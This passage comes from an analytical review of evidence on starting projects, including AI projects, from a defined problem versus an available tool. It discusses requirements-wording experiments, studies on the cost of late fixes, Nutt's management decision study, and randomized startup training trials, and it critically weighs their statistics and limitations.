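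A quarter of respondents chose the problem that customers struggle to separate what they need from a solution they already know. People were evidently asking for tools instead of results well before generative AI. These are again the opinions of people who work on requirements, and the survey gives no failure rate for projects with good requirements. The survey of machine-learning teams by Alves and colleagues found similar complaints about unclear goals and has the same limitation.

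### Experiments on the wording of requirements

Experiments can test the quality of a requirement separately from the quality of the manager who wrote it. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people from industry and universities four written requirements, some with deliberate faults. They asked the participants to turn each one into a domain model, a diagram of the things a system deals with and how they relate.

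One fault was the passive voice, which textbooks tell engineers to avoid because it can hide who does what. It made little difference to the diagrams. The other was an ambiguous pronoun, as in "when the system sends the report to the contractor, it must confirm the date", where "it" could mean the system or the contractor. Ambiguous pronouns had a strong effect on the diagrams, and in particular led people to draw connections between the wrong things.

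An earlier, smaller experiment had concluded that writing requirements in the passive voice was harmful. Frattini and colleagues reanalysed its data in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modeling* (2024) and found much weaker evidence than the original researchers had reported. Some rules for good requirements may therefore matter a lot and others hardly at all, and a company that enforces all of them may be putting effort into the wrong ones.

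The experiments are small and stop at the diagram, so they don't measure when a misreading would be caught. In a real project, an engineer who misreads "it" may learn of the mistake from a colleague the next day, or only when the contractor fails to send a date.

### Does fixing a mistake late cost far more?

The usual reason for spending time on defining a problem early is that mistakes cost much more to fix later. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that fixing a fault after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. If a fault costs £100 to fix early, an extra £2,000 of analysis that prevents one fault is worthwhile when the later fix would cost £10,000, but not when it would cost £500.

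Some popular versions of the claim have a history like that of the 80% figure. In *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, the software consultant Laurent Bossavit traced a widely copied chart credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". He learned that the institute was an internal training programme, and he found no data behind the chart.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested whether faults take longer to repair the longer they remain in software, using 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The project teams had recorded when each fault entered the software, when it was removed and how long the repair took. Faults that survived into later phases did not consistently take much longer to repair than those caught quickly.

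The projects all followed a disciplined method with frequent reviews, which may have kept late faults small. Boehm's early data came from large projects of the 1970s, when changes took much longer to make. Both sets of results could be right for their own kind of software. Neither quite tests the case for problem-first projects, because repair hours leave out the cost of building something nobody wanted. A team can quickly fix every fault in the housing association's chatbot, and it will still save less time than text messages.

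### Requirements and originality

Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014), in *Requirements Fixation*, found that stating requirements too firmly can make designs less original. They gave 42 people the same list of desired features and asked for design concepts. One randomly chosen group saw the list labelled "requirements" and the other saw it labelled "ideas". Judges rated the "requirements" group's designs as significantly less original.

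In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2021), Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph reported experiments with 42 and 34 participants, adding a version in which the requirements had priorities. Designs based on requirements, with or without priorities, were less original on average but more practical. To find out why, the researchers then recorded 21 pairs of designers talking as they worked (*How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*, 2022). Pairs who had a formal specification tended to focus on satisfying it and questioned its contents less.

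This is good evidence that a label can lead people to treat a guess as a fixed limit. However, the tasks were short, and nobody built the designs, so the judges could not know which would have worked. Ralph has long argued that many so-called requirements are only preferences, which nobody would miss if the product left them out.

The experiments are not evidence against starting with a problem, because both groups received a list of features and neither received a description of what was wrong. A team can state that applicants make too many second trips without specifying a remedy. The risk comes when the team then writes "the system should read forms" as a requirement before anyone has considered a better form.

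### What carries over to AI

The findings from software studies that probably apply best to AI projects are those about people. Customers who confuse needs with solutions, or leave out facts they consider obvious, will do the same when a supplier offers an AI agent. They may confuse needs with solutions more often, because the supplier's demonstration gives them a solution to ask for.

The result on ambiguous pronouns plausibly matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because a programmer who notices two readings can ask which one the customer meant, while a language model may pick one without asking. Many language models did this when Zhang and Coston asked them to build risk models without specifying the target. Nobody has repeated Frattini's experiment on enough kinds of AI task to show which faults in a prompt do the most damage, so companies should test their own instructions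 with and without the suspected fault.

Kamata and Tamai's result also fits AI projects, because engineers can't list in advance everything a learned system should do in every situation. But they can explain what it is for, and a tester can use that explanation to judge a case no one foresaw. A detailed list of functions that doesn't state their purpose is even less help when the functions are partly unpredictable.

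Completing the requirements before building works badly for AI projects. RAND's interviewees complained that fixed schedules suit AI poorly because nobody knows how long it will take to explore the data. Cannavale and colleagues found that teams building agents learn many of their requirements by watching a trial version go wrong. This is a reason to revise the specification often. Teams can still set the objective and the baseline first, since neither depends on how the model behaves.

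Some parts of an AI project are harder to change late than others. If the housing association wants its chatbot to sound friendlier, changing the instructions takes an hour at any stage. But if it trains a model on 20,000 past repair reports that staff have marked as urgent or not, and then realises that "urgent" should have included tenants with young babies, checking the reports again at a minute each takes 333 hours. Ready-made models have removed much of this labelling work, so some AI projects can now safely put off decisions that would have taken far more work to correct a few years ago. If the system makes decisions about people, correcting it late doesn't undo the harm it has already done, as when Michigan falsely accused people of fraud.

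Explanations for failure also go out of date. RAND published its interviews in 2024, so they mostly reflect projects in which companies trained their own models and needed plenty of suitable data. Challapally and colleagues blamed tools that could not remember earlier conversations, but suppliers have since added memory to many of them. Staff reluctance to use a system is an older problem, as the expert systems Gill studied show, and a better model would not remove it.

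## What comparisons of decisions and startups show

Three lines of research compare people who began in different ways or whom researchers trained differently. They address how a project should begin more directly than the studies of failed AI projects, which mostly have no comparison group, or the software studies, which compare clear requirements with unclear ones. One covers ordinary management decisions. The other two cover startups, young companies that are often still looking for a business that works, and only one of these two involves AI.

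### Four ways of starting a decision

Nutt collected his 356 decisions over about twenty years. They ranged from buying hospital scanners to dropping a bank's Saturday service. For each one he interviewed the manager responsible and a colleague separately about the steps they had taken, and he kept the case only if they could agree on an account. He then found out whether the organisation had put the decision to use, and checked again two years later.

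| How managers began | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Used for two years | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made idea | 131 | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| By analysing a problem | 92 | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| By setting an objective | 107 | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| By showing the need for action against outside norms | 26 | 7% | 96% | 92% |
| All | 356 | 100% | 62% | 50% |

Managers who began by analysing a problem did about as well as managers who began with a ready-made idea. The gap in full use was 2 percentage points and could easily be chance, since the usual confidence interval runs from a 15-point advantage for problems to an 11-point advantage for ideas. Managers who set an objective did better than both groups. Their decisions reached full use 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the other two groups combined, and the confidence interval for that advantage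 runs from about 4 to 27 points.

The smallest group of managers had the best record. They used a comparison with respected organisations to persuade colleagues that something had to change. In one case, a company's directors felt overloaded, so they listed what boards of comparable companies did and found that their own board was unusually involved in daily operations. The chair then took the comparison to the people whose support was needed. A licensing office could do the same by showing that a neighbouring city issues the same licence in one visit.

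Showing that a neighbour performs better is different from copying its solution. When managers Nutt studied copied the practice of a single admired organisation, 59% of the decisions reached full use, compared with 78% when they combined the best features of several organisations. The head of the University of Minnesota's medical centre studied how the University of Iowa's centre governed itself, but the model was no help because it relied on a statewide monopoly over specialist care for the poor, and Minnesota had competitors.

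### The backlog in Ohio

Nutt's clearest example of the risk of starting from a problem comes from Ohio, where officials with a backlog of benefit appeals studied how they handled claims and decided to process similar ones together.

Suppose 1,000 appeals arrive each month and staff can settle 800, so the backlog grows by 200 a month. If grouping the claims lets staff settle 900, the backlog still grows by 100 a month, and faster if more appeals arrive. In Ohio, more appeals kept arriving because a loophole in the law had accidentally made it easier to qualify. The director eventually found the loophole and told the legislature, which closed it, but by then the agency had endured constant criticism and legal action.

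Setting an objective would have helped the director only up to a point. "Nobody waits more than two months" would have left room for remedies outside the office, whereas "we handle claims too slowly" focused attention on the staff. But an objective would not have revealed a loophole, so somebody would still have had to ask why so many claims were arriving. The director's mistake was to stop at the most obvious cause.

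### What else differed between the groups

Nutt's figures, which seem unfavourable to problem-first projects, can't separate the effect of how a decision began from the effect of searching for options. He classes all 223 decisions that began with an idea or a problem as cases in which managers settled on one solution early and didn't consider others. In the 133 decisions that began with an objective or an outside comparison, managers then looked for options by studying other organisations, inviting proposals or designing something new.

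The search probably accounts for a good part of it. Across the whole collection, managers developed more than one option in fewer than a fifth of decisions, and their success rate rose from 56% to 70% when they did. Nine managers looked for packaged solutions in several rounds, using each round of vendors' proposals to write a better request for the next. All nine decisions reached full use, compared with 51% for the 34 managers who searched only once. Nutt says that managers who don't know what they want are easy to dupe, because vendors often sell a system whether or not it fits.

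People who recommend problem-first projects usually describe them as including a comparison of options, so such a project would not resemble Nutt's problem group. His evidence counts against analysing a problem and then taking the first remedy the analysis suggests.

How managers introduced a decision mattered at least as much as how they began it. Of the decisions they just announced, 35% reached full use, compared with 73% of those where they involved the affected people in a task force. One firm tried to make its departments adopt an information system that a subsidiary had built and could not sell outside the firm. The chief executive offered extra money to a department that would run the old and new systems side by side. The chosen department kept relying on the old system, fed false data into the new one, and cited the faults this caused as proof that it didn't work. An organisation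 that orders its staff to use AI takes a similar risk, even if it has defined the problem well.

Nutt didn't assign managers to a way of starting, so the four groups may have faced different situations. A manager can point to a better-performing organisation only if one exists, and its existence also shows that the improvement is possible. Managers who feel safe may be freer to set an objective than those under attack, who have to announce a remedy at once. The interviewees also reconstructed the steps afterwards, and Nutt left out cases on which they could not agree, which may have been the most contested decisions. His claim that managers who justified the need for action cut the time a decision took "by 300 percent" can't be literally true, because time can't be cut by more than 100 percent.

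Nutt counted a decision as successful if the organisation used it. By that standard, a form-reading system that clerks have to use for two years is a success even if the queues stay the same, and a system that an office wisely drops after a trial is a failure. Nutt reports that decisions in wider use also received higher ratings for value, but people inside the organisation gave those ratings. In an earlier study of 163 decisions, *The Formulation Processes and Tactics Used in Organizational Decision-Making*, Nutt (1993) judged decisions by their merit and duration as well as their adoption. That study isn't a separate confirmation, because it belongs to the series that the 1999 article draws on.

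### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Researchers can avoid the problem of managers choosing their own method by assigning methods at random. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, did this with 116 Italian startups. All the founders had ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. Half also learned to predict how their idea would perform and test the prediction, as a scientist would test a theory. The others followed their intuition. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, repeated the experiment three times and analysed all 759 firms together.

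In the later trials too, both groups learned the same techniques, often from the same instructors at different times of the week. One was the business model canvas, a one-page chart of things such as a company's customers, costs and income. The comparison group filled it in and discussed it, as business students normally do. The other founders also had to explain why the parts should fit together and produce something customers value, then write down predictions that could turn out false. Later, everyone learned to run interviews, surveys and experiments. The comparison group used these however it liked, while the instructors checked that the other founders' tests matched their predictions.

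A London founder who sold consumer electronics came to believe that technical details put his customers off, because they knew little about technology and only wanted a particular problem solved. If he was right, memory cards should sell better when advertised as the solution for a specific device than when advertised as memory cards. He tried it, and the cards sold much better and came to make up a third of his business.

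The training was close to what advocates of problem-first projects recommend. In the trial with 250 founders, it covered framing, identifying and validating the problem, choosing valid measures and setting clear thresholds for a conclusion, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which helped to fund the research. *A scientific approach to decision-making* (Coali, Novelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the teaching tools, which heavily emphasise founders' theories about the problem to be solved.

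| Trial | Startups | Effect on the chance of stopping the project | Effect on average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€6,999 |

The most consistent effect was that trained founders gave up more often. About a third of the startups stopped during the study, and the training raised the chance of stopping by 9.8 percentage points. Trained founders also stopped about 2.7 weeks sooner on average.

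The training didn't change how many times founders changed direction overall, but trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change, meaning a new kind of customer or a new offer, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The larger study corrected the 2020 trial, which had found more changes of direction and no increase in dropping out. That trial had only 116 firms, and too few of them changed direction more than once for it to detect this pattern.

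Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. A founder estimates the chance that her current idea will succeed and commits to it if that chance reaches the minimum she will accept. Otherwise she considers the next idea, switches if it looks good enough, and gives up if it doesn't. For example, if her minimum is 30%, her current idea has a 20% chance and the next one has a 35% chance, she switches. If the training makes her more aware of how she could be wrong, she may raise her minimum to 40% and give up instead. The training may also help her rank ideas before trying them, so that she tries the good ones early and a third or fourth switch rarely looks worthwhile. The model fits the results but remains an interpretation, and Camuffo and colleagues call for more direct tests of it.

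Stopping a project is good only if the project was bad, and nobody can observe what abandoned projects would have earned. A separate American trial of entrepreneurship training offers some reassurance. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, *The effects of education on entrepreneurship activity* (2026), trained founders closed their startups more often and sooner, while the surviving startups raised more outside money, raised it faster and employed more people. Part of that advantage would appear even if the training only led founders to close weak firms, which would still save them a few years. But those founders were also less likely to start another company, so the training may have discouraged some people who would have done well the next time.

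The revenue result is less certain. The estimated overall gain of €6,999 is large relative to the average revenue of €15,754, and if the training had no effect, a gap that big would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But only the Turin trial shows a clear effect on its own, and many of the startups earned nothing. The highest earner took in almost €1.5 million, about an eighth of the revenue of all 759 firms. A single firm that size raises its group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the estimated gain. All four trials found effects in the same direction, which is encouraging, but the training is unlikely to add €6,999 to a typical startup's revenue.

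Camuffo and colleagues studied founders who had already identified a problem, and compared those who examined it rigorously with those who examined it in the usual way. These trials therefore don't compare starting from a problem with starting from a solution. The method would also work for a tool-first team. A housing association that has just bought speech-recognition software could predict that plumbers who read a transcript of the tenant's call will bring the right part more often, decide that an improvement of less than ten percentage points isn't worth the trouble, and test this on 200 jobs. The trials support stating in advance what result would change the plan, which a team can do whether it started with a problem or a tool.

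### Showing startups what others did with AI

In a more recent experiment that involves AI directly, *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) worked with 515 startups in the AI Founder Sprint, an online programme run by the business school INSEAD. They wanted to know why AI often makes individual tasks faster without making firms noticeably more successful. They attribute this to what they call the *mapping problem*, the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's work. This is close to von Hippel and von Krogh's idea of finding need–solution pairs.

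A firm may gain very little from speeding up one step of a task. Suppose a clerk takes eight steps of ten minutes each to collect a payment, including checking the bank, updating the accounts and writing to the customer. An AI assistant that halves the time spent writing to the customer saves 5 minutes out of 80, or about 6%. If AI handles all eight steps and passes only the doubtful cases to the clerk, she might save an hour. But she has to see the eight steps as one task to notice the larger saving.

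Every startup in the experiment received about $25,000 in credits for AI services and a three-hour technical session each week. Half of them, 255 firms chosen at random, also attended workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after. Nielsen describes four of the examples in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. FazeShift automated all eight steps of collecting payments. Ryz Labs used AI coding tools to build three versions of a product at once, showed users the best one on a call, and rebuilt it during the call. Gamma used AI to find patterns in how people used its product and to generate new versions, so one manager could do work that had taken a team. Ranger first tested customers' software by hand, learned which steps were routine, and automated those.

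The trial is relevant to the advice to start with the problem because of what the comparison group's workshops taught. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where one of the researchers works, describes them only as covering general entrepreneurship practices. According to Nielsen, these 260 firms learned to describe their ideal customer, design tests to validate ideas, and develop products from hypotheses, following the "lean startup" method of trying things cheaply with customers before building them fully. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* likewise describes a curriculum of customer profiles and lean validation. The comparison group therefore had lessons in finding out what customers need, while the other group had lessons in where AI could be useful.

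The firms that studied AI examples found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44% more than the other group's 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks, mostly building and designing things, and were 11 percentage points more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They said they needed 39.5% less outside investment, while their hiring plans stayed the same.

### How much the 1.9 can bear

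The largest revenue gains were among the top tenth of firms. Suppose two groups each have 100 startups, and 90 in each group earn $1,000 apiece. If the other ten earn $20,000 each in the first group and $47,000 each in the second, the totals are $290,000 and $560,000. The second group earns 1.9 times as much, although 90% of its startups earn the same as their counterparts in the first. The real gains were spread more widely, but the example shows why the average is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm can expect.

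The researchers had registered their plans on 9 September 2025, the day the programme began. In *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) listed three primary outcomes: the number of uses for AI, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months after the programme. The index combined four yes-or-no measures of whether the firm had launched a product, had customers, had any revenue and had raised investment. Secondary outcomes included the amount of revenue, costs and active users.

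The 44% increase is therefore in an outcome the researchers had promised to judge the trial by, while revenue, which attracts more attention, was a secondary outcome. The revenue figure may still be right, and the researchers listed revenue as an outcome in advance. But a study with many secondary outcomes is more likely to produce a striking result by chance, especially when a few firms earn most of the money.

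In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides points out a chart in the paper in which 48.1% of the comparison group had some revenue, compared with 46.6% of the firms that studied AI examples. If the chart shows the position at the end, the workshops didn't help more firms to start earning, and the extra money came from higher revenue among the firms that had any. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers, and it is a reason to trust the ratio of 1.9 less than the finding on uses.

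The survival figures could not have been ready because, according to Buteau, the paper is dated 30 March 2026, and six months from the programme's planned end in October would run to mid-April. He adds that the experiment's ten weeks were too short to tell whether the firms pulled further ahead or got a single boost. Kim and colleagues measured how many tasks firms completed, but not the quality of the work or the number of mistakes. Thinkingaides points to one startup that used an AI agent to draft plans for clinical trials, where a misreading of the regulator's rules might not come to light for months.

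The number of uses has a weakness too, since founders who spent weeks hearing about uses for AI are likely to notice and report more of them. Two people independently checked every reported use and a third settled disagreements. This should have removed duplicates, but trivial uses, such as drafting an application to an accelerator, were still counted. Buteau reports an estimate that each additional use raised revenue by 26%. This mostly restates the same result, because 2.7 additional uses at 26% each multiply revenue by about 1.9. It also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses, although the examples may have taught founders other things, such as testing three versions of a product at once. At MedTech Corp, staff sent thousands more queries under a quota, and sales rose when the company relaxed it.

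### A fair test of the advice?

A quick reading of Kim and colleagues' study suggests that lessons in tool-first thinking worked better than lessons in problem-first thinking, and that reading has some merit. An organisation that already has AI tools and knows its customers will probably learn more from seeing what similar organisations did with AI than from another workshop on defining customers' needs. Advocates of starting with the problem rarely mention this possibility.

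But the startups had done much of their problem-first work before they arrived. Just over half had launched a product, and 55% had customers. Founders who join a selective programme have usually also heard of the lean startup method, so the comparison group may have learned little new, whereas examples of reorganising a firm around AI were scarce in autumn 2025. A fairer comparison would have used people new to both subjects.

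The examples weren't purely tool-first either. FazeShift's depends on knowing the eight steps that clerks follow, and Ranger's founder did the work by hand before automating any of it, much as a government team would in a discovery phase. Founders who copied the method would begin by studying their own firm's work. The workshops seem to have given them a reason to study all of it instead of one task that had recently annoyed them.

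Every startup in the trial had already joined an AI programme, so no group was free to do without AI. The results therefore can't show whether the extra uses of AI were better than ordinary software, a simpler process or a part-time bookkeeper. That question matters little to a startup with $25,000 of free credits, but it matters more to a licensing office, which has to pay for its tools.

Size also matters. The median startup had four people, who could change how the whole firm worked over a weekend, while at FinTech, a far larger company, the AI system still depended on another team finding time for it. Thinkingaides reports that the gains were no greater for founders with technical backgrounds or for firms already doing well. This suggests that the workshops could help ordinary managers, but the trial did not test this in any large or old organisation.

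### What the studies imply together

Startups have an advantage over most organisations because their members roughly agree on the objective. They want customers and revenue, and they find out within weeks whether they are getting them. In Nutt's terms, all 515 firms had an objective before the workshops began, and the examples of AI widened their search for ways to reach it. Nutt's best results also came from managers who knew what they wanted and then looked at several ways to get it. Both studies therefore support deciding on the result first and then searching widely, including among tools. Neither gives much support to analysing what is wrong in great detail before looking at what is available.

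That order is harder to follow in a licensing office, where visitors want shorter queues, the treasurer wants lower costs and the clerks want fewer angry conversations. If the office holds a workshop on what others have done with AI before deciding which of these it wants, staff will come back with many uses and no way to rank them, so the 44% increase in uses would be a drawback.

The startup studies also fill a gap in Nutt's, because his measure can't distinguish a sensible decision to stop from a failure. Camuffo and colleagues found that founders who had stated what would prove them wrong were quicker to stop. Kim and colleagues found that founders with more examples tried more things. An organisation needs both habits, because if it tries more uses without dropping any, it will spend more and more on systems of doubtful value. No trial has yet combined the two kinds of training, so it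 isn't known whether their benefits add up.

None of these researchers has run the most direct test, which would give a few dozen similar offices the same budget. Half would choose an AI tool, study how others use it and look for places to apply it. The other half would spend the first month finding out what slows their work and could then buy anything, with or without AI. After a year, someone who didn't know which approach each office had taken would measure waiting times, errors and cost.

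The number of offices needed depends on how much their results vary. If the change in waiting time has a standard deviation of 8 minutes across offices, and the researchers want to detect a 4-minute difference between the groups, a common rule of thumb gives 16 × 8² ÷ 4² = 64 offices in each group, or 128 in all. A country with several hundred local licensing offices, job centres or tax offices could run a trial of that size. The British and Australian government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot involved thousands of staff, but neither included a similar group that got the same money to spend on whatever was slowing them down.
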